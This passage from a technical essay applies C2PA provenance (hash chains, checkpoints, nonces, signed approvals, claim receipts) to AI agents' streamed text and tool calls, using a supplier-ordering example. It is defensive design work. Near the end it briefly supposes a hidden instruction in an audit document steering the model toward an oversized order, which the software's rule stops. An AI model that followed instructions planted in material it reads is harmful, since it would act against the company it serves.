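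A hash chain takes less computation than signing each chunk separately, but it needs signatures to make tampering detectable, because anyone who changed chunk two could recompute h2 and every later value. If company B signs only h4, company A can't verify any chunk until the stream ends. If company B also signs h2, that signature covers the first two chunks and their order. Company B then can't later present a different chunk one with the same signed h2, because the hashes wouldn't match. Separate signatures don't prevent this substitution, because company B could sign two versions of chunk one and show each to a different customer.

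A Merkle tree with one signature at the end doesn't help with early decisions, because after chunk two, company A can compute P but has nothing signed to compare it with. The tree helps later, when somebody wants to check one part without the rest. To prove that chunk three belonged to the summary, company A would pass on chunk three, L4, P and the signed root. The recipient would compute Q and then R without seeing the other chunks.

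For four chunks, the signed record might as well list all four hashes, which take 128 bytes. C2PA similarly lets a video's manifest store any row of the tree, including the bottom one. A tree saves space only when there are many chunks. With 1,024 chunks, proving that one belongs to the output takes ten hashes.

| Design | What company A can verify after chunk two | Chunk three is missing | The stream stops after chunk two |
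|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on every chunk | Both chunks and their order | The numbers jump from 2 to 4, but chunk four still verifies | Two valid chunks, and no final mark |
| Hash chain, every value signed | Both chunks and their order | Chunk four can't be checked without it | Two valid chunks, and no final mark |
| Hash chain, last value signed | Nothing | The final value doesn't match | Nothing ever verifies |
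| Merkle tree, signed at the end | Nothing | The root can't be rebuilt unless company B supplies L3 | Nothing ever verifies |

The last column shows the dangerous case, because the first two sentences recommend 5,000 castings a month and the condition comes afterwards. An intermediary that dropped the last two chunks would turn a warning into a recommendation without forging anything. The signed final mark doesn't prevent this, but company A's software can refuse to treat the summary as complete until the mark arrives.

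### Signing the text so far

The best fit for the summary is probably a variant of the hash chain that ignores chunk boundaries. After each paragraph, company B signs a checkpoint:

```text
checkpoint = Sign(k, (id, bytes so far, H(text so far), status))
```

The status is "open", "complete" or "cancelled". Company B doesn't have to hash the text from the beginning each time, because SHA-256 processes data in order and software can read off an intermediate value and continue. The final hash covers the complete text, so company B can also use it in the `c2pa.hash.data` assertion of an ordinary manifest.

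Company B would still need a manifest at the start to introduce the session key. Like any standard manifest, it would need a hard binding, here to a short opening message with the task identifier. This opening manifest could list the audit PDF and the prompt as ingredients, but not a web page that the agent decides to open while writing the third paragraph. The complete list of inputs belongs in the final manifest, and only there could Company B truthfully set `allActionsIncluded` to "true".

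The number of checkpoints determines the cost. Norsk's *C2paSigningSettings interface* mentions session keys of the Ed25519 type, whose signatures are 64 bytes long, or 88 characters in base64. For the two-kilobyte summary, the additions would be:

```text
a signature on each of 300 words      300 x 88     = 26,400 characters
a checkpoint after each paragraph       4 x 88     =    352 characters
a 10 KB manifest with each paragraph    4 x 10 KB  =     40 KB
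```

The first two lines count only the signatures, not the numbers and hashes that go with them. Even so, signing every word would add 13 times the length of the text, and four checkpoints would add about 18%. Video can carry more signatures because a second of video is much larger than a sentence.

Waiting for a paragraph also takes time. A model that writes 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second takes two seconds to write a 100-token paragraph. Company B can still send each word immediately and the signature afterward, so a person can read along while company A's software acts only on text that a checkpoint covers.

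### Units of A2A and MCP that could serve as segments

An A2A update can ask the client to append its parts to an artifact it already has, and a `lastChunk` field marks the final piece. Company B could put a checkpoint in the update's metadata, where the entry beginning with `com.example` is invented:

```json
{ "artifactUpdate": { "taskId": "task-31", "contextId": "ctx-8",
    "artifact": { "artifactId": "a-1",
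      "parts": [ { "text": "This depends on the repair of the second furnace." } ] },
    "append": true,
    "lastChunk": false,
    "metadata": { "com.example.provenance/stream": {
        "bytesSoFar": 144, "status": "open", "signature": "q83v..." } } } }
```

Agents using A2A are supposed to deliver updates in the order they produced them, but the updates have no signed sequence numbers. The protocol's `lastChunk` field is also unsigned, so an intermediary could set it to "true" on chunk two and drop the rest. Company A's software should look for the signed status instead.

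Checkpoints over the text so far also help after a broken connection. A client can resubscribe to a running task, and the stream then starts with the task's current state. If that state contains the first half of the summary as one long text, the client can't verify signatures on the original chunks without a record of where each chunk ended, but it can verify a checkpoint using only the number of bytes covered.

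Status updates can also contain messages, such as "No serious defects found so far". These messages aren't part of the artifact, so a signature on the artifact doesn't cover them. An agent profile should either require separate signatures for them or prohibit agents from acting on them.

MCP has less to sign in pieces because a tool's result comes as a single response, so the price result needs only one ordinary signature. During a long call, a server can also send progress notifications with a rising counter, an optional total and an optional message. That message could contain content an agent might use, such as "lowest price so far: €4.12". A tool with a very long result could return it in pages over several calls and sign each page as a separate asset, with the page number and total number of pages in the signed data.

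### Differences between text and video

A video segment can be played on its own because the encoder prepares it that way. Streamplace cuts its segments at keyframes, which are complete pictures that a player can decode without the earlier ones. Text has no keyframes. Chunks may be a word or a page long, and a badly written program might cut between the two bytes of an "é". Company B can place its checkpoints at the ends of sentences, but a reader who sees only "This depends on the repair of the second furnace" still can't tell what "This" refers to without the sentence before it.

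Relaying a stream is harder for the same reason. Norsk's software can check an incoming video segment and record it as the parent of the outgoing one. An agent that translates company B's summary as it arrives might merge two sentences or move a clause, so its output wouldn't match the original piece by piece. It could record only that everything it had written so far came from everything it had read.

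A failed check also has different consequences for an agent than for someone watching live video. Haller notes that the aim in live video is to make the problem visible so that viewers or systems can react, rather than to block playback by default. A viewer who sees a warning has lost a few seconds of a match, but an agent that has ordered 5,000 castings may not be able to cancel them. The agent's software should therefore stop at the first gap or failed signature.

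The beginning of a summary can mislead even when it is correctly signed. Nobody tampered with the first two sentences of this one, but the fourth removes the reason for a large order. Company A could let its agent do reversible work early, such as looking up the price of C-40 or drafting the report, and make it wait for a signed "complete" before placing an order.

An A2A update can also replace an artifact instead of adding to it. If company B's agent sends a corrected text, the signatures on the withdrawn version remain valid. An intermediary could withhold the correction, or someone could later present the old version as company B's opinion. A revision number in the signed data would let company A tell the versions apart, and the final manifest should contain the number of the authoritative version.

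Unlike most broadcasts, an agent's output can change when its recipient interrupts. Company A might stop the summary after 120 words, or send a message halfway through asking for only the furnaces. If company A stops the summary, company B can sign a last checkpoint with the status "cancelled", which distinguishes a deliberate stop from an attack or a lost connection. If company B's server crashes, nobody signs an ending, and company A should treat the text as incomplete.

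In the second case, the opening manifest lists only the original prompt, so it no longer describes the rest of the text. Company B could close the stream and open a new one, as a broadcaster does when a session key expires. The new manifest would list the second prompt as an input, along with the unfinished text if that text was still in the model's context.

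## Interactive tool calls and the assumptions that fail there

A tool's result usually arrives in a single response, so the price tool can sign it once, without the checkpoints that a stream needs. But the price's signature has to establish more than the factory photograph's, because the price answers a particular question from one customer at one moment, while the photograph shows the same building to everyone, whenever they open it. C2PA's standard checks don't cover the question, the customer or the time.

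### How an old price passes every check

Suppose the price tool returned a price of €3.60 for part C-40 to company A's agent in March and signed the result. By October the price has risen to €4.12. The agent requests the price again, but an intermediary that kept the March result returns it with its manifest.

Company A's validator finds that the hash matches and the signature is valid. Even if the tool's certificate has expired since March, the time-stamp shows that the tool signed the result before the expiry, so the validator reports it as trusted. The agent orders 500 castings, expecting to pay €1,800, and the supplier sends an invoice for €2,060.

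A replay attack resends a genuine message where it no longer applies. The same thing can happen without an attacker, for example if a misconfigured cache returns a stored reply.

C2PA intends time-stamped signatures to remain verifiable indefinitely, which a photo archive needs. Its implementation guidance describes a problem similar to the replayed price, in which someone replaces the manifest of an old video of civil unrest and presents the video as recent. A news producer searches a repository, finds the original manifest and notices its earlier date. This check relies on a disagreement between the two manifests, so it would not catch the replayed price, which has only one, genuine manifest.

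A signed lookup time would let the agent reject old results, but it doesn't show which question the result answers or who asked it. To fix this, company A's agent can include a nonce, a random value that it uses only once, in its request:

```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example.provenance/request": {
    "nonce": "Vb3kq0ZxT1u8yLr5mWc2Dg"
  }
}
```

The `id` that every MCP request already has is no substitute, because it may be a simple counter that returns to 7 in the next program run. The tool then adds a created assertion to the result's manifest. All these fields are invented for this example:

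```text
"com.example.tool-response": {
  "requestHash": H(tool name, arguments, nonce),
  "recipient":   "company-a/purchasing-agent",
  "issued":      "2026-10-07T09:14:02Z",
  "expires":     "2026-10-07T09:29:02Z"
}
```

| Addition | What company A's software checks | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Request hash | It matches the request just sent | The price of C-41 in reply to a question about C-40 |
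| Nonce, inside the request hash | The hash includes this call's random value | The March reply to the same question |
| Recipient | It names company A | Another customer's price |
| Expiry time | It hasn't passed | A genuine price that the agent kept for too long |

The recipient's name matters because a nonce isn't secret. Company C, another customer with different terms, could copy company A's nonce into its own request and get a signed reply with its own price. The request hash would match company A's request, and only the recipient's name would be wrong. The tool must therefore take that name from the authenticated connection, since company C could write any name in the request.

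The assertion doesn't need to repeat the nonce. Leaving it out improves privacy, because an outsider who sees only the manifest can't find the part number by hashing likely requests. Company A then has to save the original request so that an auditor can repeat the check.

The order goes in the other direction, from the agent to the tool, so the ordering tool does the checking. A unique order identifier replaces the nonce, and the tool must store the identifiers it has received. An expiry time on each order keeps this list short. A tool that receives 10,000 orders a day, each valid for 15 minutes, needs to store about 104 identifiers at a time on average. If an identifier arrives twice within that time, the tool should return its first confirmation without placing a second order, so that the agent can safely repeat a request after a lost connection.

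### An order is an act

The text of an order has provenance in C2PA's sense, like any other digital content, but the order is meant to change the supplier's records, which the manifest does not cover.

Suppose company A signs the request and the ordering tool signs the reply "order 8841 accepted". The two manifests are good evidence that company A's software sent this request and that the tool gave this reply. They don't prove that the supplier's system contains the order. The tool might sign the reply before the database saves the order, and the save might then fail. The connection might also drop after the tool places the order but before the reply arrives, which leaves company A with a signed request and no evidence of the result.

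C2PA's guidance for version 2.2 describes a similar limit for cameras. A reader has "only the Signer's good word" that a recorded time and location came from a reliable source. C2PA suggests hardware attestations, which are statements from secure hardware, as stronger evidence. For an order, attestations might show which software sent the confirmation, but not what happened in the supplier's warehouse.

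A second source would be more useful. Company A's software could look up order 8841 through a separate status call a minute later, preferably one that the supplier's order system answers and signs itself. A delivery note would later add further evidence. Each record should contain the order identifier so that an auditor can connect them.

The sequence of events also matters more for an order than for most edits, because a buyer's approval doesn't count if it was given afterwards. C2PA recommends listing actions chronologically but doesn't require it, and its guidance is to rely on each action's `when` field if it has one. Company A can avoid relying on recorded times by putting a hash of the signed approval in the order's manifest, since the approval must then have existed before company A signed the order.

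The approval itself answers a question that C2PA's signature can't. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may make it. They recommend deciding the second question at every tool call, based on:

- the chain of parties, from the person who gave the task to the tool that carries it out
- the operation, its target and its arguments
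- the limits of the authority that the person delegated
- the time and session
- the provenance evidence

A manifest can supply the last item and protect the arguments from tampering. The limits have to come from someone with the authority to set them. A buyer's approval could have this form:

```text
approval = Sign(k_buyer, (approval 7731, supplier S-118, part C-40,
                          at most 600 pieces, at most EUR 4.50 each,
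                          until 7 October 2026, 18:00))
```

Company A's software should check the approval and mark it as used in one database operation. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could each find it unused and place an order.

### Receipts for claims and the runs behind them

A reader of the supplier report might also ask whether the sentence "C-40 costs €4.12" came from the price result. The ingredient list shows that the model received the result, but doesn't connect it to this sentence. A footnote and an activity log could help, but either one may be correct and still belong to a different answer or run.

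Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, propose a record that ties these pieces together. Their system, EC-Agent, makes a receipt for each claim in an agent's answer. In the supplier example, it might record:

```text
claim         "C-40 costs €4.12", characters 310 to 326 of the report
evidence      "4.12", characters 14 to 18 of the price result, with a hash
execution     hash of all recorded events up to the answer, in order
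source state  version of the price list, and the agent's access to it

receipt hash = H( label, H(events), H(claim), position of the claim,
                  H(evidence), H(run and source details) )
```

A verifier finds the sentence at the recorded position, rereads the source passage, hashes the events again and compares the results. If someone moves the receipt to another sentence, run or source version, at least one of these checks should fail.

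The researchers tested ten kinds of substitution, such as swapping receipts between runs, with 128 trials of each. The verifier detected 1,275 of the 1,280. When a claim came from elsewhere, the full receipt detected 99.2% of cases, while a comparison system that stored citations and logs separately detected 18.0%, or 22.7% with a shared run identifier. The five substitutions the verifier missed came from five different groups. Exact comparisons should catch every real substitution, so a fault in the software or the test cases seems a more likely cause than a weakness in the hashes.

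The receipts also identify source versions. In a separate test with changing documents, the best-performing version of the system rejected 189 of 190 outdated sources and 190 of 192 passages that the agent wasn't allowed to read. It recognised an outdated document by comparing it with a list of current versions. The same check could detect the March price only if the price database provided such a list, or a version number that rises with every change.

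A valid receipt doesn't mean that the evidence supports the claim. People judged 384 pairs of claims and source passages, and a test that checked only whether the receipt was valid accepted 93.8% of the pairs they judged unsupported. A filter that also compared numbers, names, dates and contradictory words accepted 7.3% of them. Company A could easily add such a filter for prices, because every price in the report should appear in a price result.

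The substitution results depend on trustworthy software to run the agent and record its events. The receipt doesn't prove that an observation is authentic; Hu and colleagues leave that proof to an outside source, such as a signed log or secure hardware. The receipt contains hashes but no signature, so someone who controls all the stored files could apparently change them and compute a new, consistent receipt. The basic test of the format used simple claims copied from document titles. The researchers' package includes one small example that others can run from start to finish, but reproducing the main results requires more data.

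Unlike the receipt, a C2PA manifest has a signature that leads to an identifiable signer and a hash that covers the whole output. But it has no standard field that connects a sentence to a passage and a step in a run, as the receipt does. Company A could combine the two by putting the receipt's hash in a created assertion. The signature would then cover the receipt too, but readers would still have to trust company A's recording software.

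### The cost of signing 200 results

An agent that compares castings from several suppliers might make 200 tool calls to check prices before it places one order. Signing each call would go against C2PA's advice to sign sparingly, because each manifest may require credentials from online services and a large number of manifests is harder to validate.

OpenAI published some real file sizes in February 2024, when it added Content Credentials to images from its DALL-E 3 model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Announces Watermark For Authenticating DALL-E 3 Images* reports that one image grew from 287 to 302 kilobytes through the API, and from 287 to 381 kilobytes through ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI equips DALL-E 3 with C2PA metadata to increase transparency*, the ChatGPT version also recorded that the image came from ChatGPT. The credentials therefore took up about 15 and 94 kilobytes. For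 200 results of one kilobyte each, the additions would be:

| Record added to each result | Size | Total for 200 results | Compared with the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest of the smaller size | 15 KB | 3.0 MB | 15 times |
| Manifest of the larger size | 94 KB | 18.8 MB | 94 times |
| Receipt of the EC-Agent type | 1,876 bytes | 375 KB | 1.9 times |
| Ed25519 signature in base64 | 88 bytes | 17.6 KB | 9% |

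A price needs no thumbnail, so its manifest might be smaller than an image's, but it would still include the certificates and time-stamp. C2PA's guidance suggests compressing large manifests on small assets, but compression would save little on hashes, keys and signatures, which look like random data. Many companies can still afford to store three megabytes of manifests per task. At 1,000 tasks a day, that comes to about 1.1 terabytes a year.

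Computing time matters less. CodSpeed, a service that measures software performance, publishes benchmarks for the open-source C2PA library. In one 2026 run, signing a 100-kilobyte file took 1.6 milliseconds (TIFF) to 16.6 milliseconds (SVG), and reading a signed file took 2.7 to 12.1 milliseconds. At these rates, 200 results would take 0.3 to 3.3 seconds to sign and 0.5 to 2.4 seconds to check. These estimates are rough because the benchmark used a simulated processor and files 100 times larger than a price result.

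The signature itself probably accounts for little of this time. *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (2026) measured the steps of signing a small digital credential, which is closer in size to a price. On one test machine, putting the data into canonical form took 0.042 milliseconds, the Ed25519 signature 0.037 and the SHA-256 hash 0.002. Running all three steps once for each of the 200 results would take about 16 milliseconds.

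Time-stamps would probably cause the longest delay. Assuming each time-stamp request takes 50 milliseconds over the network, 200 requests in sequence would take ten seconds. A single time-stamp for the whole batch would avoid almost all of this delay.

To sign a batch, the price tool can hash the 200 results and sign the list of hashes, which is 6.4 kilobytes long. With a Merkle tree, it signs only the top hash, and company A can later prove that one result belonged to the batch with at most eight other hashes, or 256 bytes. *Revision-Bound Evidence Cuts* (2026) explains why the signature must also cover the number of items. With three and four results, the trees are:

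```text
three results   top = H( H(L1, L2), L3 )
four results    top = H( H(L1, L2), H(L3, L4) )
```

To prove that the first result belongs to the batch, company A supplies L2 and the hash on the right. A recipient can't tell from this hash alone whether it represents one result or two. The same proof could therefore come from a batch of three or four, unless the tool signed the number of results.

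The tool should keep the batch in one assertion rather than create one per result. CodSpeed's *fix*, a page of test results for a proposed change to the C2PA library, describes a limit on the number of assertions in a manifest.

| What the signer signs | Added data, with 15 KB manifests | When company A can check a price | Whose signature covers the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result | 3.0 MB | When it arrives | The price tool's |
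| One batch of 200 | About 21 KB | When the tool closes the batch | The price tool's |
| Only the finished report | 15 KB | Never independently | Company A's |

Signing only the report takes the least work, and it may be enough for a report that people read and can check themselves. But anyone who doubts a price would have only company A's record of it. Signing in batches preserves the tool's evidence for an audit, but the agent may need to act before the batch closes.

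For the supplier example, combining batch and individual signing seems best. The agent can compare suppliers using results that the tool later signs as a batch, then request a new, individually signed price for the one part it intends to buy. This limits the extra work of individual signing to the price the agent will act on, which is also only seconds old.

### From advice for people to a rule for software

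C2PA mostly assumes that a person will read its results. Its user experience guidance starts with a small icon that viewers can recognise quickly, followed by a short summary of the signer, the time and the content's origin. When a fingerprint search finds a possible match, C2PA recommends that a person review it. This assumption doesn't suit an agent about to place an order, which needs a decision.

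Programs can already request some provenance checks. OpenAI offers developers an API that looks for its credentials and watermarks in supported files. But OpenAI warns that a positive result doesn't confirm that the content is accurate or in its proper context, and that a negative result has several possible explanations. The developer must decide what the program should do in each case. OpenAI hasn't yet extended these signals to text, so the service couldn't check the price or the summary.

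*Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), a security audit of video generators, uses a stricter verifier. It accepts a file only if the overall result is "valid" or "trusted" and the success codes for the signature and the content hash are both present. It rejects files with any failure code except `signingCredential.untrusted`. This exception was necessary because videos from one vendor, BytePlus, had certificates from an authority that Mozilla accepts for email but that isn't on the C2PA Trust List.

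An earlier, looser version of the check ignored the "untrusted" code on 173 files, so it could have accepted an impostor's certificate. The strict version keeps its own record of the expected authority and the organisation the certificate should name. It makes an exception only if both match and the certificate was valid at the relevant time. Company A could use the same approach for its price tool.

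The following rule is a sample for company A's software, which should apply it outside the language model, just before sending the order:

```text
REJECT if
  the price result's hash, signature or expected signer doesn't match
  its request hash or recipient doesn't match
  the order's supplier, part or currency differs from the price result
  an earlier order used the same approval

GET A NEW PRICE, at most twice, if
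  the price has expired or has no manifest
  a manifest lookup timed out

ASK A BUYER if
  two attempts produced no valid price
  the approval is missing, invalid or expired
  the order exceeds the approved quantity or price
  the summary has no signed "complete" mark
  the validator returned a code that this rule doesn't cover

PLACE THE ORDER only if no line above applies
```

The buyer has approved up to 600 castings at up to €4.50 each, so the software places an order for 500 at €4.12. If a hidden instruction in the audit leads the model to try to order 5,000, the software prompts the buyer for approval. The software rejects the replayed March price because the request hash doesn't match.

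The rule handles temporary faults separately because a failed lookup isn't evidence of tampering. Young and colleagues make a similar distinction when they classify combinations of checks. They attribute one contradictory result to a probable timeout in the manifest registry. A hash mismatch may also have a harmless cause, such as a library that changed the spacing. The software can't tell this from an attack, but rejecting the result does little harm because the agent can ask for the price again later.

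If a busy buyer is asked too often, they might start to approve orders without reading the questions, which can make their answers worthless. Suppose company A places 200 orders a day, the rule has five conditions for asking, and each applies for a harmless reason 2% of the time, independently of the others. Then 9.6% of orders lead to a question, or about 19 a day. The approval screen should therefore show which condition applied and the relevant figures, and company A should fix the most common causes.

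The ordering tool needs its own rule because it can't assume that company A applied its rule correctly. The tool should at least check company A's signature, the order's identifier and expiry time, and whether this customer may place orders of this size. Some mistaken orders will still pass both rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using manifests alongside logs and contractual warranties. The contract could determine who pays for castings ordered by mistake.

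### Assumptions for files, streams and calls

The table applies C2PA's main assumptions to the content in the supplier example. Its judgements and proposed changes are inferences from the specification and the agent protocols.

| Assumption | Finished files | Streamed text | Tool calls | Change needed for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The content means the same to every recipient | Holds | Mostly holds, but a summary may depend on its prompt | Fails | Sign a request hash and the recipient's name |
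| An old signature remains useful | Holds | Holds for a completed text that nobody has replaced | Holds for audits, fails for decisions | Add a nonce or unique identifier, and an expiry time |
| The content is complete when the signer signs it | Holds | Fails | Holds for the result, fails for progress messages | Sign checkpoints and a final status |
| The bytes stay the same in transit | Usually holds | Holds if the recipient joins the pieces exactly | Often fails | Sign canonical JSON or a preserved string |
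| The content itself can lead to a lost manifest | Often holds for images | Weak for short or rewritten text | Fails | Send an open identifier |
| The record describes an object | Holds | Holds | Fails for orders | Link the request, confirmation and later status |
| The signer's identity is enough for a decision | Often holds for a reader | Depends on the use | Fails for orders | Require a separate, limited approval |
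| Manifests are few | Holds | Fails if every piece has one | Fails | Sign batches, and sign important calls individually |
| A person judges the result | Usually holds | Holds if a person reads along | Often fails | Write a rule for rejecting, retrying, asking and accepting |
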